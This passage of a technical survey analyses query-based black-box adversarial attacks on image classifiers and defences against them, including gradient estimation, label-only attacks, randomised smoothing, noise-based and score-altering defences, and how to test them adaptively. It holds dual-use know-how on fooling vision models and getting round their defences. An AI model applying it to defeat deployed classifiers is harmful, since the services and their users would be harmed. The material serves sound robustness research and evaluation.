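
A count of one or two thousand queries therefore depends on a large perturbation budget. At 4/255, the same calculation for Inception v3 gives about 17,000 directions. Tariolle and Yger (2026), in *Opportunistic Target Selection*, ran Ilyas and colleagues' method on ResNet-50 with a budget of 8/255 and a limit of 5,000 iterations, and it fooled the network on only 25% of images. The smaller budget can't fully explain this low success rate, because by the square law 5,000 iterations at 8/255 should be equivalent to about 2,000 at 0.05. Differences in the network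 or the method's settings probably matter too.

### Patterns in the gradient

Ilyas and colleagues' method starts each gradient estimate from the previous one, because successive gradients during an attack are closely aligned. It can also estimate one value for a whole square tile of pixels, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients.

Tiles with sides of t pixels reduce the number of unknown values from D to D/t². The best tiled version of the gradient has some cosine c with the true gradient, so k measurements now give a cosine of about

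c · t · √(k/D),

and the number of measurements needed falls by a factor of (ct)². If neighbouring entries were unrelated, c would be 1/t and tiling would save nothing. If 5 by 5 tiles kept a cosine of 0.4, the attack would need a quarter of the measurements. The saving has a limit, because no number of queries can raise the cosine above c. Larger tiles therefore suit attackers with few queries and large budgets.

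On the images that NES fooled under the ℓ∞ budget, the two priors together reduced the average number of queries from 1,735 to 703. They reduced the failure rate by a larger factor. Using the previous gradient roughly halved it, and adding tiles more than halved it again.

*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reduces the number of unknowns in another way. It varies a compressed description of the image rather than the pixels, and a network produces the pixels from that description. Again, the attacker can only find directions that the compressed description can express.

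### Estimating only the signs

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly built SignHunter, an attack that searches directly for the gradient signs FGSM needs. It starts with a guess at the signs, flips them all, and keeps the change if the loss rises. It then tries flipping the first half of the signs, the second half, each quarter, and so on down to single signs.

Even if each query revealed exactly how many signs were right, an attacker would need at least D/log₂(D + 1) queries to be sure of all of them, about 14,900 for Inception v3. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly prove that SignHunter eventually does at least as well as FGSM if the small test steps measure the slopes accurately. For Inception v3, their guarantee requires over a million queries, four times as many as flipping the signs one by one, so SignHunter's practical advantage comes from its early flips.

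Suppose the gradient's entries follow a bell curve and have no pattern. With random starting signs, most of the effects within a block of m entries cancel, leaving about 1/√m of what the right signs would give. Choosing the better overall sign for each block makes these remainders add up, so the attack achieves 1/√m of the full gain, which equals √(number of blocks/D). Random directions follow the same law, so searching only for signs doesn't by itself reduce the number of queries needed. Any large reduction has to come from patterns, for instance when the starting guess is uniform within a block and the true signs mostly are too.

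With a limit of 10,000 queries per attempt, SignHunter failed 3.8 times less often than the best earlier attacks and used 2.5 times fewer queries, averaged over MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and both norms. It needed only 12 queries on average against an ordinary MNIST network. By the flat formula, 12 measurements would be enough for a 784-pixel digit only if the perturbation budget were 8 times the distance to the boundary.

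### When the attacker sees only the label

If a model returns only a class name, small changes to the original image usually reveal nothing, because the answer stays the same. *HopSkipJumpAttack* therefore starts from an image that the model already gets wrong and searches between it and the original for a point on the decision boundary. Around that point, roughly half of all small random changes give the wrong answer. The attack reverses the random changes that give the right answer and averages them with the rest, and the average points roughly at right angles to the boundary. *GSBA^K* (2025), a related attack that also uses scores, produced worse results on ResNet-50 when it ignored the changes that gave the right answer.

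Seeing a label instead of a number makes surprisingly little difference at this stage. On a flat boundary, N random changes give a cosine of about √(0.64N/D), so the attacker needs only 57% more changes to reach the same cosine as with exact slopes.

*HopSkipJumpAttack* proves a bound on the error that curvature causes. The cosine between the expected estimate and the true gradient at the boundary is at least

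1 − 9L²s²D² / (8G²),

where s is the length of the random changes, G is the length of the gradient, and L limits how fast the gradient can change. To keep this bound fixed as D grows, s has to shrink in proportion to 1/D. The bound applies to the average over infinitely many changes, so it doesn't tell the attacker how many queries to make.

*GeoDA* (Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) bounds the error in its estimate after N queries. In units where the useful part of the estimate has length 0.8, the bound is slightly more than √(D/N), so it guarantees nothing about direction until N exceeds about 1.6D. The attack works with far fewer queries because it tolerates a very noisy estimate. Even when the error is ten times as long as the useful part, the cosine between the estimate and the correct direction is still about 0.1.

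Label-only attacks need many queries mainly because they start far from the original image, where a curved boundary can face quite a different direction than it does at the point nearest that image. Rahmati and colleagues point out that even unlimited queries at one boundary point wouldn't reveal the shortest path from the image to the boundary. GeoDA moves from the original image along the estimated direction until it reaches the boundary, estimates the direction again there, and repeats.

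### When estimating a gradient pays

Queries made to estimate a direction don't shorten the perturbation until the attack uses the estimate. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2021), in *SurFree*, avoid these queries by trying out directions without estimating a gradient. They report that SurFree shortens perturbations faster than HopSkipJump and GeoDA when the attacker has only a few hundred to a thousand queries.

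A later attack, CGBA, combines the two ideas. *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (2025) explains the geometry that SurFree and CGBA share. The shortest path from an image to a flat boundary meets the boundary at a right angle. Lines from any point on a semicircle to the two ends of its diameter also meet at a right angle, so a semicircle whose diameter joins the original image to the current adversarial one passes through the nearest boundary point in its plane. SurFree chooses the plane using a random direction, while CGBA uses an estimate of the direction perpendicular to the boundary.

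*When does gradient estimation improve black-box adversarial attacks?* (Gesny et al., 2024) calculates when estimating the gradient is worth the queries it uses. It derives the smallest number of estimation queries for which CGBA's expected perturbation is shorter than SurFree's after the same total number of queries.

A rough version of the calculation shows why there is a minimum. Suppose each search along a semicircle takes 10 queries, the boundary is flat, and the perturbation is still nearly parallel to the boundary. A random direction then adds about 1/D to the squared cosine between the perturbation and the shortest path. An estimate from Q queries adds about 0.64Q/D but takes Q + 10 queries in total, including the search. Per query, estimation gains slightly more than a random direction at Q = 2 and almost six times as much at Q = 100.

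This calculation favours estimation much more than Maho and colleagues' results do. This may be partly because GeoDA, unlike CGBA, discards its old direction whenever it makes a new estimate, so it doesn't build on earlier progress. Curvature may also make early estimates less useful, because the attack makes them when it is farthest from the original image.

### What a substitute model is worth

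An attacker can get a partly correct direction from the gradient of a substitute model, without querying the attacked model. If the input has D dimensions and this gradient's cosine with the true gradient is α, it is about as useful as α²D random measurements. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging Decision Boundary Information* reports average cosines of 0.016 and 0.0021, which on a 224 by 224 image are equivalent to about 39 measurements and less than one. These averages may understate how useful the gradient is for individual images, because an attacker can reverse a direction whose cosine is negative.

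Cheng and colleagues' attack combines both sources by biasing its random directions towards the substitute's gradient. To find out how good the substitute is, the attacker first uses one query to measure the slope along the substitute's gradient, then estimates the length of the true gradient from slopes in a few random directions. Ten directions typically give that length to within about 20%. Dividing the slope along the substitute's gradient by this length gives α.

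The best amount of bias depends on α and the number of queries. For 50 queries on Inception v3, the paper's formula uses the substitute's gradient alone if α is above 0.019, avoids its direction completely if α is below 0.0019, and mixes the two between these values.

This way of combining the substitute's gradient with queries has a weakness, which is that it ignores the queries when α is high. If the attacker measures the slope along the substitute's gradient once and makes all other measurements at right angles to it, the squared cosine of the combined estimate is about the sum of the two squared cosines, α² + k/D. At a magnitude ratio of 10, a substitute with a cosine of 0.05 would reduce the number of measurements needed on Inception v3 from 2,700 to about 2,000, and one with a cosine of 0.1 would make queries unnecessary.

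Most evidence about substitute models comes from undefended networks. *RobustBlack* lists the tests behind several theories of why attacks carry over from one model to another. The test behind the theory that similar gradients are responsible used handwritten digits and no defended network.

### Choosing a wrong class early

An accurate gradient estimate can still give an attacker a poor direction if the loss is the wrong one. Many untargeted attacks only try to lower the probability of the correct class. The lost probability spreads over many wrong classes, but the shortest path to a misclassification leads to just one of them.

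Tariolle and Yger tested a remedy in which the untargeted attack runs for a few iterations and then targets whichever wrong class has the highest score. They applied it to SimBA, which changes one component of the image at a time and keeps the changes that help, and to Square Attack, which changes random square patches. On 100 ImageNet images, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and a limit of 10,000 iterations, the remedy raised SimBA's success rate on ResNet-50 from 43% to 70%, and Square Attack's from 81% to 94%.

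They also measured how well SimBA's perturbations lined up with a reference direction. For the reference, they ran the untargeted attack, noted which class it ended in, and ran a targeted attack on that class. After 500 iterations, the ordinary untargeted attack's perturbation had an average cosine of 0.174 with the reference, an angle of about 80 degrees. When the attack chose a target early, after 7.3 iterations on average, the cosine was 0.865, or about 30 degrees.

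The reference is another attack's output, so these angles don't measure direction error relative to the shortest path. Part of the increase is also expected, because an attack that aims at the same class as the reference, with the same random seed, will make many of the same changes. The success rates are better evidence that committing to a class helps.

SimBA's success rate depends heavily on which wrong class the attacker aims at. Choosing one at random reduced it to 14%. Aiming from the start at the class that came second on the unaltered image gave 79%, compared with 80% when the attacker waited to choose the class, so the original scores already contain most of the information the attacker needs.

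Early targeting didn't help Ilyas and colleagues' method, or Square Attack with a loss that compares the correct class with the highest-scoring incorrect class. In a test on ResNet-50 with up to 15,000 iterations, using that loss without early targeting gave a success rate of 98.7%. Without that loss, the rate was 85% for the ordinary attack and 98% with early targeting. Early targeting therefore mostly corrects for a poor choice of loss.

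### Robust models and real services

Tariolle and Yger also attacked two adversarially trained networks, a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50, using 50 images. SimBA succeeded on 22–28% of them and Square Attack on 56–70%, with no significant benefit from choosing a target. On the robust ResNet-50, the attacks either succeeded within 100 iterations or reached the limit without success for all but 9 or 10 images. An average query count would hide this split because it would describe only the easy images.

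They call the remaining images "genuinely infeasible", but reaching a query limit doesn't establish that. By the flat formula, an image whose boundary is at half the perturbation budget would need about 38,000 measurements, even though a white-box attacker could easily fool the network on it. Running a strong white-box attack on the same images would show how many are impossible to attack within the perturbation budget and how many just require too many queries.

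The practical burden of a query also varies. *HopSkipJumpAttack* mentions that Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests per minute at the time, so 1,735 queries would have taken about a minute. A service may notice a long series of similar images. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) points out that label-only attacks usually count all queries equally, although queries that return certain classes can cause the attacker more trouble.

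Published success rates may not carry over to commercial services. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* notes that recent studies reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but it found the attacks less effective in its own tests on cloud services. It attributes the gap to several common mistakes in the earlier evaluations. The square-root law assumes that the service returns accurate answers, but some defences, such as the one in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026), try to make the answers less useful for estimating a gradient.

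## What the tolerance means for defences

A perturbation of length r and direction error θ crosses a flat boundary at distance ρ if r cos θ ≥ ρ. A defence can increase ρ, or change the perturbation's length and direction before it reaches the classifier, as a camera does unintentionally. It can also make the right direction harder to learn, but this only affects attackers who have to learn it from queries.

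### Moving the boundary away

Adversarial training moves the boundary farther from the images and makes it flatter. During training, an attack such as PGD perturbs each image within a budget, and the network learns to classify the perturbed version correctly. If the attacker's budget stays the same, the magnitude ratio falls, so the attack tolerates less error in both direction and size. The table applies the flat rule to an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

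| Boundary distance ρ | Magnitude ratio | Largest direction error | Length a perfectly aimed attack can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 5.6 | 80° | 82% |
| 0.25 | 2 | 60° | 50% |
| 0.4 | 1.25 | 37° | 20% |
| 0.48 | 1.04 | 16° | 4% |
| over 0.5 | below 1 | no direction works | none |

The first two rows roughly match Olivier and Raj's results for CIFAR-10 networks without and with adversarial training. Moving the boundary from 0.09 to 0.25 also multiplies the number of slope measurements a black-box attacker needs by almost eight. But an attacker who can raise the budget in proportion to ρ regains the old tolerance.

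*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects results for 186 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defences with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The networks date from 2024 or earlier. The last column compares each network with an ordinary one of the same or a similar architecture.

| Benchmark and budget | Networks | Mean accuracy, no attack | Mean accuracy under attack | Mean loss of clean accuracy |
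|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The most robust CIFAR-10 network under the ℓ∞ budget is 93.6% accurate on clean images and 75.28% accurate under AutoAttack. The attack therefore finds a successful perturbation for about a fifth of the images that the network classifies correctly when they are clean.

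The losses in the last column are approximate because about half of the comparisons use a related architecture instead of the same one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 loss falls to 14 points and the others change by about half a point or less. Bunzel also compares the networks with the best ordinary classifier on each benchmark. Those losses are larger, partly because the best classifiers have better architectures.

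Accuracy under attack is the share of images for which the attacks find no direction that works within the budget. It doesn't show how precise an attack must be on the other images. Two networks with the same score could differ greatly in this respect, since one's boundaries might lie just inside the budget and the other's very close to the images.

The protection also weakens quickly as the perturbation grows. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) tested PGD-based adversarial training at four perturbation sizes. As the size increased, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 47% to 33%, 22% and then 11% on CIFAR-10, and from 24% to 4% on CIFAR-100. With a method that uses less compute and trains on single-step perturbations, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell to zero at the largest size.

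### A vote under noise

Adversarial training gives no guarantee, because a better attack may find a perturbation that AutoAttack missed. Randomised smoothing does give a guarantee. In the version Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019, the defender adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of many copies of the input, runs the network on them all, and outputs the most common answer.

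Suppose the network gives the right answer on a fraction p of all possible noisy copies, where p is more than one half. Then no perturbation shorter than

σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result of the vote, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell-curve probability Φ. This length is the certified radius. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, it is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32, which happens to be the average length that Carlini and Wagner needed to fool an undefended Inception v3.

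The proof is based on the worst possible network. A perturbation δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the length of δ. This harms the vote most if all the copies that the network gets wrong lie beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Before the shift, a fraction p of the cloud is on the correct side of that boundary, so the boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p) from the image. The attack must move the centre of the cloud that far before half the copies are on the wrong side. Any other arrangement of the errors requires a longer perturbation.

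Gaussian noise has the same spread in every direction, so the calculation depends on the length of δ but not on its direction. Even an attacker who knows the optimal direction exactly will fail if the perturbation is shorter than the certified radius. The certificate does not assume anything about the shape of the network's real boundary.

With σ = 0.25, the noise on a 224 by 224 colour image has a length of about 97, or 300 times the certified radius in the example. An ordinary network can't classify such noisy images accurately, so the defender has to train it on noisy images or remove the noise first. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, the smoothed network was both correct and certified at a radius of 0.5 on 49% of ImageNet images. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised this to 71% in 2023 by cleaning the noisy copies with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing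 noise step by step.

The defender must also estimate p from a sample. If the network classifies all 1,000 copies correctly, the defender can be 99.9% confident only that p is at least 0.993, which limits the radius to 2.5σ. With 100,000 copies the limit is 3.8σ. Guo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PuriDefense*, consider this kind of defence too slow for online image services, which may handle millions of images a day.

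An ℓ2 certificate also guarantees little against perturbations within the usual ℓ∞ budgets on large images. Changing every value of a 224 by 224 image by 4/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 6.1. Certifying that length at p = 0.99 would require noise with a standard deviation of 2.6, while pixel values only range from 0 to 1.

### Disturbing the perturbation on arrival

A defence that needs less computation is to add noise once, or compress the image, and then classify it normally. This can work if the perturbation only just changes the classification. Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared six such defences: three kinds of random noise and three kinds of compression, including one that reduces the number of colour levels. They attacked ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet with PGD and the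 Carlini-Wagner attack. Both attacks were tuned to stay close to the original image, and neither took the defence into account.

The attacks reduced accuracy to zero when there was no defence. Adding the right amount of noise or compression restored it to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet, compared with 94% and 76% on clean images. All six defences worked best when they changed the image by about the same ℓ2 distance, so the amount of change mattered much more than its form.

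The 85% recovery rate under random noise suggests that the wrong region is thin near the attacked images, with the correct class on several sides. If the boundary were flat, noise would push an image lying just beyond it back across at most half the time. Dziedzic and Krishnan also found stronger curvature at adversarial images, where the largest second derivatives of the network's confidence were on average about ten times as large as at the originals.

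The same geometry explains why only some noise levels work. Suppose the wrong region around an attacked image is a ball of radius 10, with the correct class outside, and the image is at depth m inside it. Random noise leaves the ball at a length of about √(20m − m²), by the earlier formula for a spherical boundary. Noise of length 0.63 is therefore enough at a depth of 0.02, but a length of 3.1 is needed at a depth of 0.5.

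But the defender can't add unlimited noise, because it also causes errors on clean images. For the CIFAR-10 network, Dziedzic and Krishnan measured the accuracy of clean images under uniform noise. (The lengths are calculated from the noise level.)

| Largest change to a pixel value | Typical ℓ2 length of the noise | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 93.6% |
| 0.009 | 0.3 | 93.5% |
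| 0.03 | 1.0 | 92.6% |
| 0.07 | 2.2 | 85.2% |
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 70.7% |

Noise of length 0.63 would reduce clean accuracy by less than one percentage point, whereas noise of length 3.1 would reduce it by more than 20. Useful noise must be large enough to undo the attack but small enough not to spoil the image. An attacker who uses a larger perturbation raises the lower limit but not the upper one, so a large enough perturbation leaves no useful noise level.

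Dziedzic and Krishnan call this range the recovery window and show it closing for one ImageNet photograph. They increased the strength of a Carlini-Wagner attack in steps and classified 100 noisy copies at each noise level. When the attack was weak, adding more noise changed the network's answer from the wrong class to the right one, and then to an unrelated class. As the attack became stronger, the range of noise levels that gave the right answer shrank and finally disappeared, although a person still couldn't see the perturbation. We can't determine from one photograph how large a perturbation is usually needed to close the window. On heart recordings, the defence worked with disturbances of ℓ2 length between 0.7 and 1.6.

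Attackers can also defeat these defences without knowing which one they face. In another CIFAR-10 experiment, the attacker assumed that the defender used Laplace noise, which has more large values than Gaussian noise, and adapted to it only once. Accuracy under the five other defences fell from over 91% to between 3% and 39%, and accuracy under Laplace noise fell to 47%. With unlimited rounds of adaptation, the attack reduced accuracy to zero.

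Noise helped more when the network was trained with it. The best results came from adding noise before every convolutional layer, during both training and use, and combining this with adversarial training. But part of the noisy network's apparent robustness came from the noise making the attack's gradients less reliable. Averaging PGD's gradients over ten random draws of the noise reduced accuracy by about 10% compared with ordinary PGD.

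### Detecting an attack by its response to noise

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, use noise to detect adversarial images rather than to repair them. Their detector adds noise to many copies of the image and measures the average change in the predicted class's lead in score over each other class. If the lead over some class shrinks far more than is normal for that pair of classes on natural images, the detector reports an attack and suggests that class as the true answer.

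The noise doesn't have to change the network's answer for this to work. In their tests, noise raised the probability of the true class faster than that of any other alternative, but never enough to make it the most probable class. The difference from the 85% recovery above is probably due to the size of the attacks. Dziedzic and Krishnan used perturbations that stayed as close to the image as possible, while Roth and colleagues ran PGD on CIFAR-10 with its full 8/255 budget. Roth and colleagues' perturbations crossed the boundary 43% of the way along on average, leaving more than half their length beyond it.

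They conjecture that attacked images lie in "adversarial cones", narrow regions that the correct class surrounds. To support this, they moved images along the attack's direction and sideways, in random directions at right angles to it, and averaged the network's predictions. The probability of the correct class rose on both sides of the attacked image. Sideways movement would have made no difference if the boundary were flat, so the rise is evidence that the region is curved.

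One of their reasons for expecting cones is weaker. They argue that adversarial directions must be sensitive to changes in angle because those directions would otherwise be easy to find. This doesn't follow in high dimensions, because random search would miss even a cone that extends 80 degrees from its axis.

The reported detection rates are high:

| Network | Attacks detected | False alarms on clean images |
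|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 99.1% | 0.2% |
| Two smaller networks, CIFAR-10 | 94–95% | 0.8–1.4% |
| Five networks, ImageNet | 99.6–99.9% | 0.3–1.9% |

A false-alarm rate of 1% can still be a problem when attacks are rare. If one image in 10,000 is an attack, a detector that catches 99% of attacks and has a 1% false-alarm rate raises about 100 false alarms for every attack it detects.

These attacks were also not designed to evade the detector. Roth and colleagues tried a version of PGD that averages its gradient over 100 noisy copies at each step, which favours perturbations that keep working under noise. The detection rate on the WideResNet fell to 71.4%, with a false-alarm rate of 4.5%. After the system corrected the attacks it caught, its accuracy was 56%, about the same as an adversarially trained WideResNet's 55% under ordinary PGD. Its clean accuracy was higher, at 92% compared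 with 87%. Dziedzic and Krishnan note that later attacks adapted to the defence broke many of the noise- and compression-based defences of these years.

### Making the direction harder to learn

A defence can spoil a black-box attacker's slope measurements by adding noise to the input or to the scores the model returns. The attacker then has to repeat each measurement and average the results. Averaging n measurements reduces the noise by a factor of √n, so if the noise is five times as large as the difference the attacker wants to measure, averaging 25 measurements reduces it to the size of that difference.

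PuriDefense uses a pool of small networks, called purifiers, trained to turn attacked images back into clean ones. It splits each image into patches and sends each patch to a randomly chosen purifier. Because each patch goes through only one purifier, adding more to the pool increases the randomness without slowing the system.

Guo and colleagues tested it with five query-based attacks. The table shows accuracy under Square Attack, the strongest of them, with ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

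| Defence | CIFAR-10: no attack | 200 queries | 2,500 queries | ImageNet: no attack | 200 queries | 2,500 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 26.6% | 0.9% | 76.5% | 37.6% | 5.2% |
| One fixed purifier | 86.3% | 21.0% | 2.1% | 67.7% | 34.5% | 5.1% |
| Random input noise | 77.1% | 64.1% | 60.5% | 64.7% | 62.3% | 60.1% |
| PuriDefense | 84.1% | 77.3% | 67.8% | 66.7% | 65.0% | 59.1% |
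| Adversarial training | 85.5% | 77.5% | 67.3% | 57.5% | 52.9% | 46.8% |

On CIFAR-10, an attacker would need more than 12 times as many queries to do the same damage to a network defended by PuriDefense as to an undefended one. The undefended network lost 68 points of accuracy after 200 queries per image, while the defended network lost only 16 after 2,500. The fixed purifier gave almost no protection against 2,500 queries, so PuriDefense's randomness is essential.

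PuriDefense lowers clean accuracy by about 10 points on both datasets, which makes it less impressive, though Guo and colleagues call the defended accuracy comparable to the original. On ImageNet, three of the five attacks were so weak that the undefended network was still 61–66% accurate after 2,500 queries. PuriDefense scored 63–66% against the same attacks, so its loss of clean accuracy almost cancelled out its protection. Plain input noise also did slightly better than PuriDefense against 2,500 queries of Square Attack on ImageNet.

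### Giving the attacker a wrong gradient

An attacker can average out random errors but not consistent ones, so *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* changes the returned scores deterministically. For each input, the defence keeps the top class and searches for nearby scores whose slope points as far as possible from the true one. An attacker who follows the returned scores moves in a poor direction. The search makes the model about 15% slower.

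The paper reports how often attacks succeed within 1,000 queries against a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 or an ℓ2 budget of 1.

| Defence | Loss of clean accuracy | Ilyas and colleagues' method, ℓ2 | SignHunter, ℓ∞ | Square Attack, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 83% | 99% | 99% |
| Noise on the input | 1% | 12% | 66% | 81% |
| Noise on the scores | 0.6% | 13% | 39% | 64% |
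| Random rescaling of the scores | 0% | 4% | 21% | 47% |
| Locally reversed slopes (AAA) | 0.1% | 3% | 32% | 43% |
| Gradient confusion | 0% | 1% | 15% | 31% |

Gradient confusion did best in these three columns, but AAA did better against Square Attack on the transformer ViT-B/16. The attack succeeded on 27% of ImageNet images against AAA and 34% against gradient confusion.

The lower success rate at a fixed limit is better evidence than the paper's average query counts that queries became less useful. The averages include only successful attacks. Square Attack's average fell from 112 queries without a defence to 11 with gradient confusion because the defence stopped the attack on all but the easiest images.

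It is less clear why the defence works so well. Over 100 steps of Square Attack on ten CIFAR-10 images, the misleading scores turned the attacker's direction by only 25 to 28 degrees on average. By the flat rule, a 28-degree error requires a perturbation 13% longer. The deviations were larger on ten ImageNet images, many near 50 degrees, but a 50-degree error still requires a perturbation only 56% longer.

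Square Attack, though, tries random changes rather than following a gradient, and keeps the ones that seem to help. If the gradient of the returned scores is at an angle θ to the true gradient, a small random change is misjudged with probability θ/180°, which is 16% at 28°. These errors would slow the attack but probably wouldn't cut its success rate from 99% to 31%. The changed scores may also create points where no small change appears to help. The paper says its angle measurements don't establish the cause.

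### When the attacker already has a good direction

None of this helps much against an attacker who knows the model's weights or has a good substitute for the model. Such an attacker can compute the perturbation elsewhere and submit the finished image once, so the defence has no series of measurements to spoil. Changing the scores can't stop that image, because the defence keeps the same top class for every input. The decision boundary and the tolerances for size and direction therefore stay the same.

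The same limitation applies to attacks that use only the model's label, because they don't use the altered scores. Guo and colleagues make this objection to an earlier defence that changes the model's output.

Input noise barely affects a well-aimed perturbation when the boundary is flat. PuriDefense's tests used noise with a standard deviation of 0.041, which typically moves an image only 0.041 towards or away from the boundary. A perturbation that goes 0.1 past the boundary would still work about 99% of the time. Noise is more effective in thin, curved regions, as in the recovery experiments, but an attacker can avoid these regions by using a larger perturbation or an attack that averages over noise.

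Raising the number of queries an attack needs can still be worthwhile. A service that limits each account to a few hundred similar images may stop an attacker who needs several thousand. This works only if the limit can be enforced and the attacker has no useful substitute model, and the defence controls neither condition.

### Testing a defence that relies on imprecision

Defences that move the decision boundary also work against precise attackers. Other defences work only when the perturbation is barely large enough to cross the boundary or the attacker's estimate of the direction is poor. Attackers can often overcome these problems by using larger perturbations, making more queries, or averaging gradients over the defence's randomness, so we must test such defences against these methods before trusting their success rates.

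The tolerance gives a rough idea of how much to increase the perturbation budget and the number of repeated measurements when testing a defence. By the flat rule, a defence that turns the attacker's direction by up to 60 degrees should be tested with twice the nominal perturbation budget. If a defence adds noise n times as large as the signal, the test should allow at least n² repeats per measurement. The tester can then keep raising the budget and the number of repeats until the attack's success rate stops growing.

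An adaptive test also has to suit the defence. The gradient-confusion paper ran two adapted versions of Square Attack on ViT-B/16. One succeeded on 24% of images. It averaged ten answers to each query, which is pointless against a deterministic defence because all ten are the same. The other, which changes its search direction when progress stalls, succeeded on 30%. The ordinary attack succeeded on 34% in the main experiment, so if the ℓ∞ budget was the same, neither adapted version was a demanding test. An attack that used only the labels and ignored the scores would have been more informative.

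RobustBench discourages entries that use randomness or solve an optimisation problem for each input, on the grounds that such defences often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the model much more robust. It makes an exception for defences with a provable guarantee, such as randomised smoothing. By that standard, PuriDefense and gradient confusion both need stronger evidence than a low success rate against existing attacks.
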